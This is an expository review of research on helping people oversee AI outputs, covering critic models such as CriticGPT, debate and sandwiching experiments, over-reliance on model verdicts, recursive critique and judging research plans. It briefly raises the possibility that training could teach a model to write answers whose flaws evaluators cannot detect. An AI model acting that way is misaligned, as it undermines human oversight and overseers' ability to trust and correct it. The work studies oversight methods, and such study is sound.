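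In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts on subjective questions. Those who saw a model's suggested labels were no faster, but they felt more confident and strongly tended to adopt the suggestions. Questions about code usually have firmer answers, so people might reject bad suggestions more often, but the experiment is still a good reason not to assume a time saving that nobody has measured.

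If the critic saves work on written reviews, it might not do so on ordinary comparisons. The work saved would also have to outweigh the months people spent inserting bugs and rating critiques.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of which had nothing to do with code. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of answers that one evaluator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another evaluator reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the evaluator agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second evaluator gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

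The 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a check without that selection, so the two figures do not show that critiques made people four times as good at finding mistakes. The number of mistakes found also depends on how many answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues do not report.

| Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers | Answers reviewed | Ratings substantially lowered |
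|---|---|---|
| Second look without critiques | 1,000 | 60 |
| Critic flags a quarter | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags half | 500 | 120 |
| Critic flags all | 1,000 | 240 |

If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, evaluators would have lowered as many ratings as in an unaided second look at all the answers, while reviewing only a quarter as many. This could save a lot of time even if the critiques did not help anyone understand an answer better. The critic might simply be good at selecting poor answers, which a second evaluator would also have rated poorly without reading the critique.

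To separate these effects, researchers could give the same flagged answers to two groups of evaluators and show the critiques to only one group. They would also need an independent way to decide which ratings were right. Some evaluators may have lowered a rating because the critique sounded convincing, just as people in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment moved toward the suggestions they saw. In the other 76% of cases, evaluators did not think the critique justified a substantially lower rating, so most of the reported problems were false, minor or unconvincing.

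Still, the test is the study's best evidence that the critic was useful beyond code. CriticGPT was trained to criticize programs, yet it led evaluators to hundreds of apparent errors in a collection that was mostly about other things. Evaluators also found more real problems and saw fewer hallucinated ones when McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly.

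### Short programs and false alarms

The altered programs in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% of the answers had no more than 660. None of the tasks involved several files or required the critic to navigate a larger project. McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread over many lines, which may be difficult to locate or explain in a single comment. For instance, a program might store a time in minutes in one place and read it as hours in another. Each line can look correct by itself, so a comment on either one would have to explain both.

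Larger changes may be much harder to review, though the evidence is difficult to interpret. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 small changes with artificial bugs and 50 real changes from public software projects. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of real problems it found with the share of its comments that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on the artificial bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the artificial ones, and the locations of the real bugs were inferred automatically from the lines developers later changed. The drop could reflect length, the kind of bug or unreliable labels.

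OpenAI later concluded that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can look through a whole project and run its code.

CriticGPT produced nitpicks and hallucinated bugs at a lower rate than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate quite high. Newer models can do much better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six recent models review Python and Java functions. The models rejected 3.7% of correct functions when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and suggest a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty functions either way. These rates can't be compared directly with CriticGPT's, because Farrag counted wrong verdicts on correct programs, while McAleese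 and colleagues counted critiques with at least one false complaint, mostly about programs that did have a bug. The results depend heavily on the model and the kind of code. Mahmud's 12 reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

Farrag's study also casts doubt on how false alarms are counted. Farrag first checked the functions against the strongest public tests, but models that had to explain and fix the problem still rejected 16.0% of the functions labeled correct. On closer examination, many of the rejected functions had real defects, often with unusual inputs such as very large numbers. In 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases, a model that rejected the function had already named the defect. Some of the "hallucinated" bugs in the 2024 study may likewise have been real bugs that evaluators did not recognize, especially where they lacked the specialist knowledge to check.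 Evaluators could equally have accepted false claims about unfamiliar libraries.

The project did not train a new version of ChatGPT on assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. In experiments where test suites established which of two programs was correct, an early critic did not significantly help evaluators choose the right one.

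## Whether assisted evaluators judge correctly, 2022 to 2025

An assisted evaluator may write a better critique and still choose the wrong answer. To measure whether evaluators choose correctly, researchers need questions with known answers, for instance from a test suite, an exam key or a panel of experts. The results of assistance are much more mixed in these experiments than in ratings of critiques.

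### Picking the working program

McAleese and colleagues tried this with code. They took hard problems from a collection similar to DeepMind's Code Contests, a set of programming-competition problems, had ChatGPT attempt them many times, and used test suites to identify which attempts worked. Evaluators then saw one passing and one failing solution to the same problem, with or without critiques of both. They had 20 minutes to pick the passing one and could not run any code. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

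Evaluators became much less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critiques did not significantly help them at any difficulty. The researchers called the results "broadly negative".

The researchers suspected that the cause was an imbalance in computation. ChatGPT seldom solved problems hard enough to trouble evaluators for 20 minutes, so the researchers needed many attempts to get one that passed. The critic had only one try at each solution. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a test suite can pick out the one success. But a model that usually gets the problem wrong will often overlook the bug in the failing program when it writes a single critique, and it has little basis for recognizing that the other program works.

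The critic was also an early one, about the size of GPT-4, and it ran without the search procedure that later made CriticGPT's critiques more thorough. McAleese and colleagues did not study the effect of giving the critic much more computation, and they expected the test to become more useful as critics improved. The result is therefore weak evidence about critiques in general. But model-written critiques gave no clear gain in the 2022 comparison experiment either, so the gain was close to zero in both of OpenAI's tests of the judgment that RLHF depends on.

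### Gains from talking to a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues found large gains in a 2022 experiment from a much simpler kind of help, talking to a chatbot. The experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable at a task than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants do the task with the model's help, and the researchers check their answers against the experts'.

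One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes for each question. The model had the full text in its input. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation at any time, but they could not search the web when answering the exam questions.

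| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model outscored both the model alone and people alone by about 10 points or more. However, each human score comes from only four participants who answered 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth member from each group for scoring too high alone, at 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. The exclusions were reasonable because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help. The excluded MMLU participant scored higher alone than the others averaged with assistance.

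Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. An evaluator producing training data would not have that feedback, but it probably made little difference here, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. For the stories, they often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text. They had no such text to check for the MMLU exam questions, and sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the vote was right only 81% of the time.

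### Debates between human writers

Two studies by another group used the same stories to test debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced writers read each story in full, then wrote short arguments for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with one to three quotations from the story. A writer earned 10 cents whenever a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents when the judge chose a wrong one, so writers had good reason to make the misleading arguments convincing.

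The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations for both answers, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. The accuracy figures below cover only the questions, roughly half of the total, whose wrong answer had fooled or tempted earlier readers both with and without a time limit.

| What judges saw | Accuracy | Median time, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
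| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The quotations made judges faster and more accurate, and adding the arguments improved neither speed nor accuracy further. Judges were slightly more likely to pick an answer with a longer argument, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 reported ignoring the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

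The writers in that study didn't respond to each other, so the debates lacked the rebuttals that should expose a lie. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They picked the 16 most accurate of 32 judges, gave them five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. Everyone saw the quotations. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining more strongly, judges gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

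People wrote the arguments, so the weakness of 2022 language models cannot explain these results. But the debates were very short, and the judges already had the best quotations from both sides. Arguing about a quotation gives a judge little new information. A longer debate could direct judges to parts of the story they had not seen.

### Why assistance has to beat deference

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the MMLU conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that many of them simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

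That rule could produce most of the gain without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. A person who knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the rest from four options will get about 55 right. If they instead accept the model's answer on the other 60, and it is right on 57% of those, they will get about 74, close to the 75% that Bowman and colleagues measured. This gain will disappear as models become able to correctly answer nearly every question their evaluators can. Recchia and colleagues note that the rule does not explain the gain on the stories.

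A strong model also makes it harder for any method of assistance to improve on the model's own answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, an evaluator can reach 75% accuracy in seconds by accepting every answer. A method that takes 20 minutes and reaches 74% is both slower and less accurate. Accepting every answer is still no substitute for evaluation, because it never catches a mistake. Assistance is therefore useful only if evaluators who use it fix more mistakes than they introduce.

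Experiments on debate have often used consultancy as the baseline. An adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. Open consultancy is harder to beat because the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, and agreeing with a good model works well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

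### Two attempts to counter confirmation bias

Their first study had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants made a guess, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which was meant to stop them from settling on one too early.

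In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and could check facts online. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up. To check a translation into Lojban, for instance, GPT-4 suggested finding the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

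| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Study 1:** GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| **Study 2:** GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% |
| People who also received research suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

In the first study, the two assisted groups together scored 71%, significantly below the model. The 4-point advantage of reading both arguments was not statistically significant. Those arguments did help when the model's direct answer was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

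The conversations show how people did worse than the model they were consulting. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant, and people got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they also missed about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. Catching contradictions may not work with models that are wrong but consistent.

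The research suggestions in the second study made no significant difference overall. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who received them did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers clarified the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so the study tested mediocre assistance.

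Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, and was no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4. After their research, participants were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. For example, someone who confirms that "klaku" means "cry" may trust the whole translation, although the mistake could be elsewhere in the sentence.

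The study cannot show how much seeing GPT-4's answer first was to blame. Only the ten people in the last row of the table researched the questions without seeing it, and they were not part of the randomized experiment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

### Evidence without a verdict

If people trust a model's conclusion too much, one remedy is to hide it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested several ways of presenting the same assistant's work to see which avoided this deference.

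The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as ground truth. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single unaided participant and 80.6% for a majority vote of participants.

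The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided people. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This division of work could also save a lot of time, because people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. But nobody checks the rest, and by the study's figures, the model would have made about 125 mistakes in those 1,638 sentences. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it may work less well on new ones.

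Separate groups of about 72 people then rated the uncertain sentences with different kinds of help. These are the accuracies of individual participants on the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | All sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

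The last figure is estimated from the other two in its row. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the model was right and didn't reduce it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but also led people to over-rely on it and repeat many of its mistakes. A verdict with a confidence score had a similar but smaller effect. People who saw only the verdict also did worse when it was wrong, but not significantly.

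Two other forms of help had little effect. Evaluators scored 68.7% with search results but no selected quotations, so the benefit seems to have come from the model's choice of evidence. They scored 64.9% with opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate", which was not significantly different from no help. The arguments did not cause over-reliance, but people may have ignored them because they contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides.

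Suppose a more accurate model were right on 90% of a set of sentences, and people responded to it as they did here. Their accuracy would rise from about 70% without help to about 82% with the full display, but accepting every one of the model's verdicts would give 90%.

Every form of assistance made people slower on individual sentences. Search results alone slowed them the most, perhaps because people had to read through the results to find anything useful. Offering to double people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy made them slower still, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance.

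In a larger follow-up, groups of people used the quotations to rate the uncertain sentences. Combining their majority verdicts with the model's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3%, the study's best result. But everyone who had taken part before could join, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice. In a later round with more experienced participants, unaided people reached 74.1% on the uncertain sentences and the quotations no longer helped. The full display with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance needs to change as evaluators improve.

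### How a useful critic can lower accuracy

Relying too much on a critic can cancel its benefit, even when it finds real bugs that evaluators would have missed. Suppose evaluators must accept or reject 100 programs, 20 of them faulty. Without help, they reject 10 of the faulty programs and mistakenly reject 4 of the 80 sound ones. With a critic, they catch 6 more faulty programs. But the critic also reports nonexistent bugs in 24 sound programs that they would have accepted, and they believe half of these reports, so their total errors rise from 14 to 20.

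| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Sound programs accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 86 | 80 |

Evaluators now catch 80% of the faulty programs instead of 50%, but their overall accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. It would not fall if they believed at most 6 of the 24 false alarms.

The result also depends on how many programs are faulty. If *p* is the share of faulty programs, *g* the increase in the share of those that evaluators reject, and *f* the increase in the share of sound programs that they reject, accuracy changes by

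*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.15 = −0.06, a loss of 6 points. If half of the programs were faulty and nothing else changed, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.15 = +0.075, a gain of 7.5 points. An experiment with mostly faulty answers can therefore make a critic look helpful even if it would lower accuracy on ordinary work, where most answers may be sound. A developer may still prefer the critic if accepting a faulty program is much worse than rejecting a sound one, but in that case accuracy is the wrong measure of success.

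### Where help raised accuracy

The clearest gains came when the help gave people information they lacked and could quickly check, such as a quotation from a story or website. In experiments by Parrish and colleagues on stories and by Jain and colleagues on facts, selected quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments or verdicts did not improve it further. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people received research suggestions about what to look for, but had to find and interpret the evidence themselves.

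To outperform the model they are judging, people also need to know something it does not, or at least make different mistakes. Participants in the MMLU experiment had some of this knowledge, as did the fact-checkers on sentences where the model was unsure. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects in which people did little better than guessing without help, and neither of their studies produced a team that beat the model. In the contest-code test, the limitation was the critic, which could not give evaluators the help they needed with the hardest problems.

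These comparisons span different tasks, models and groups of people, so they suggest an explanation without proving it. They also don't settle how written critiques affect evaluators. A critique directs an evaluator to a particular line, which can be as useful as a quotation, but it also includes a claim that the line is wrong, which can mislead as a verdict can. An experiment could separate these effects by showing some evaluators only the highlighted lines and others the full critiques, then checking which group more often picks the working program.

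## Flaws that critics miss or cannot explain, 2022 to 2026

A critic model can help an evaluator with a flaw only if it finds the flaw and describes it well enough for a person to check. The model may correctly rate an answer as probably flawed but still write a comment about something trivial. An evaluator who checks that comment learns nothing about the real problem and may accept the answer.

### Comparing what a model detects with what it explains

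In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this failure by comparing how well the same model writes answers (generation, G), estimates whether an answer contains a flaw (discrimination, D), and describes the flaw (critique, C). People's abilities differ in a similar way. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but it is hard to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

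| Gap | How it is calculated | Meaning of a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| GD | Discriminator minus generator | The model can tell when its own answers are poor |
| GC | Critic minus generator | Critiques can help people pick out the model's better answers |
| CD | Discriminator minus critic | The model detects flaws that it does not explain |

The CD gap matters most for assisting evaluators. If it were zero, the model would be pointing out every flaw that it could detect.

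An answer, a probability and a written comment have no common scale, so Saunders and colleagues scored each ability by the quality of the answers it produced or selected. The model wrote two answers to a question. The generator's score was the average quality of one answer. The discriminator's score was the quality of the answer it considered less likely to be flawed. For the critic's score, the model wrote one critique of each answer, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was. The score was the quality of the answer with the less serious problem.

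One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same model. Choosing at random gives a win rate of 50%, and a perfect choice among *N* answers gives at most 1 − 1/(2*N*), or 75% for two. The limit is below 100% because the formula treats the ordinary answer as one of the *N*. With two answers, a perfect chooser picks the ordinary one half the time, and that tie counts as half a win. If a chooser picks the better of two answers with probability *p*, its win rate is 0.25 + 0.5*p*. A win rate of 60% therefore means that it chose correctly 70% of the time, and a 5-point gap between two win rates means a 10-point gap in correct choices.

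### Better critics, but a steady gap

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though evaluators found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst models'. The models' skill as critics therefore grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws in their summaries. Saunders and colleagues did not regard this as a fundamental trend, and they did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to write answers whose flaws are especially hard to describe.

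On summaries, larger models were better at both detecting and explaining flaws, but the CD gap was positive and about the same at every model size. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer than when they saw only the one that the model rated most helpful of the eight, and that single critique worked better than one picked at random. Even with eight critiques, people's choices seemed to be worse than the discriminator's.

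Some of this gap may not come from flaws that the model could explain. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might rate an answer as poor because it recognizes the writing style of an evaluator whose answers tend to be poor. The measurements also relied on evaluators' opinions of the summaries, so a model gets no credit for detecting any kind of error that evaluators consistently overlook.

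Four artificial tasks avoided that second problem, because a program could check both the answers and the critiques. The results differed by task.

| Task | What a valid critique does | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize part of a text | Describes a flaw that a person accepts as real | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold | Names a condition that does not hold | Positive |
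| Add two six-digit numbers | Names a wrong digit and gives the right one | Negative |
| Answer two reading questions | Names the question with the wrong answer and gives the right one | Negative |

A negative gap probably arises because the program checks the critic's guesses, not because the model can explain flaws it has not detected. If a model suspects that one digit of a sum is wrong, it can name the digit in a critique, and the program will confirm or reject the guess. When the same model acts as a discriminator, it has to rely on its suspicion alone. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to judge its own critiques. They still considered the outside check an advantage of involving a person, since evaluators can do the same for any critique that is easy to verify.

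On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have narrowed as models grew. But on the reading questions, the critic was already nearly perfect at explaining what was wrong with a faulty answer, and had more trouble telling whether an answer needed criticism.

### Bugs that the discriminator missed and the critic caught

The CD gap uses the discriminator as a measure of what the model knows. McAleese and colleagues tested that idea in 2024 while training critics on code with inserted bugs. They trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, and added good and bad code from many other sources to make them as accurate as possible. Small models struggled, and accuracy rose steadily with size.

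McAleese and colleagues then looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. If the discriminator had captured all the knowledge in a model of this kind, critics should have missed nearly all of these bugs, but they caught about 54%. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they did not investigate the gap further.

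One possible explanation is that writing a critique helps a model find flaws. A critic works through the program and comments on particular lines, while a discriminator only outputs one number. Saunders and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022, comparing it to the way models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning.

A critique counts as a success if any of its comments identifies the inserted bug, even if the others are false, whereas a discriminator loses accuracy with every false alarm. The 54% therefore does not mean that the critics would have given better verdicts on those programs. The result does rule out using the discriminator as an upper limit, because a critic could match it and still fail to mention bugs that the model could have described.

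Saunders and colleagues also described a case in which a critic should do better than a discriminator. If nobody has discovered a common security hole, people will label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole if the model can predict that a person would accept the explanation after reading it. Holes that the model cannot explain to anyone remain a danger.

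### A simple debate with one critique

If people can judge critiques more reliably than answers, they could stop judging answers. In a two-step debate, one model gives an answer, another criticizes it, and a person rejects the answer if the critique is helpful. Saunders and colleagues simulated this with their largest model, using its prediction of whether a person would find a critique helpful. They took pairs of honest and misleading summaries of the same text and checked how often the model's critiques identified the honest one. They compared this with the discriminator's direct estimate of whether each summary was flawed.

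Generating more critiques and keeping the one with the highest predicted helpfulness improved accuracy, but it leveled off below the discriminator's. This suggests that a simple debate would have worked worse than ordinary RLHF for these summaries.

One of their randomly chosen examples illustrates a likely reason. The question was why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The model wrote five critiques of the answer, and all five were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Two proposed the wrong correction, and an evaluator marked the other three as helpful. Under the debate rule, any of those three would have been enough to reject the answer, even if everything the answer said about Pompeo was accurate. Saunders and colleagues thought a model trained to predict how serious a flaw is, rather than whether a critique is helpful, might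 do better.

They also expected debate to be more useful on harder tasks. Their evaluators' mistakes may have come mostly from occasional carelessness, and such random errors average out when a discriminator trains on enough labels. Debate can help more when answers mislead most evaluators in the same way.

### Critiques of critiques

A person who cannot judge a critique could get help from a second critique that assesses the first. McAleese and colleagues did not know when this extra step would become worthwhile. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each step. They argue that a review of a long mathematical proof is easier to check than the proof itself, because the checker can start from the steps the reviewer picked out instead of having to find the crucial ones.

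In the first experiments, people wrote all the responses and critiques. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full time labeling data. Some answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these responses, criticized them and gave their own answer. At the next level, a participant saw the question, both responses and two critiques, then answered. Each test had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each level. The cells below give the results for answering, criticizing answers and criticizing critiques, in that order.

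| Test | Accuracy (%) | Minutes | Confidence, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1, 58.1, 60.9 | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8 | 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66.3, 82.5, 90.6 | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5 | 3.2, 3.9, 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6, 78.7, 84.4 | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0, 75.0, 79.7 | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7, 84.4, 85.9 | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 |

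Accuracy rose at every step, and people usually took less time, but the reported times cover only the last person's work. In mathematics, a critique of critiques also requires two answers and two ordinary critiques, which brings the total to about 74 minutes. Five people could answer the question independently in a combined 73 minutes or so, and their majority vote was right 81.8% of the time.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, critiques of critiques beat a vote of five answers on all five tests. Their advantage was much smaller over a vote of three ordinary critiques, which takes about the same total effort. It was 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the puzzles, 1.0 on the civil service exam and 0.2 in English, and there was none in Chinese. On a 64-question test, one question is worth 1.6 points. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people benefit from criticizing two existing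 answers, but only slight evidence that a second level of critique helps further. A third level, tried on the English and mathematics tests, raised the number of correct answers by four in English and two in mathematics.

The same participants then judged the work of two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, on harder questions. Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final answer.

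| Accuracy (%) | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

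People who judged two of the model's answers did better than the model in all four cases, though only by about one question in the last case. Results did not improve steadily with further levels, and the deepest level did worse than the one before it in three of the four cases. Confidence did not closely follow these declines. For the smaller model's English answers, it rose very slightly at the last level while accuracy fell by 3 points.

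Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, which left out the errors that are hardest to expose. When a model always gets a question wrong, both of its answers are wrong, and if they agree, the person has no contradiction to notice. In separate tests without people, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic that saw two wrong answers found the right answer 1.1% of the time, compared with 55.5% when one of the two was right. Most of the models in those tests struggled to improve on their first answers at any level of critique.

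### Judging research plans

Research plans are hard to judge because they have no answer key. A plan may take months to carry out, and even then a disappointing result does not prove that it was a bad idea. Developers who want AI systems to do alignment research still need some way to judge such plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

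Getting reliable labels was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text.

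Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The human figure of 77% comes from comparing these labels with scores drawn at random from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures measure agreement between experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. A reader on the forum LessWrong also objected that the setup in *TASTE* gave too few resources for a considered opinion.

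With 92 pairs, one standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance, and all the other models' scores could be due to chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with more reasoning.

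The models erred partly by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. Both they and the researchers had been told not to dwell on this, yet it drove 42% of the models' stated justifications when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points.

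### Naming a flaw without giving it enough weight

Planted flaws allow a firmer test of the same skill. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from well-reviewed machine learning papers and had a model write a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as leaking test data into training or tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. A typical plan had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed 2% of them. Models saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one.

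Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both presentation orders on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. This result is not comparable to the similar human figure in *TASTE*, because a model that guessed would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, and the researchers had already removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. Some of the remaining errors may also come from invalid pairs in the benchmark. Reviewers with graduate training judged an estimated 86% of the pairs to be valid, but when they checked 79 of the pairs that three strong models had all failed, they judged only 52 valid.

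Models made many of their wrong choices despite being able to identify the flaw. When one of the more capable models chose the sound plan in one order but the flawed plan in the other, its explanation for the right choice correctly named the planted flaw more than 86% of the time. One model called it a red flag that an experiment excluded failures from its win rate, then praised the same exclusion when the plans were swapped. Models also excused flaws because a plan disclosed them, described them in detail or followed common practice.

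In 2022, the concern was that a model might detect a flaw without being able to explain it. The models that Ebadian and colleagues tested could explain the flaw but did not treat it as decisive when judging the plans. A person who reads such a critique may be able to correct the verdict, if they can tell which of several true criticisms matters most. Telling the models that one plan contained a flaw improved their accuracy on the harder pairs, and naming the type of flaw improved it further.

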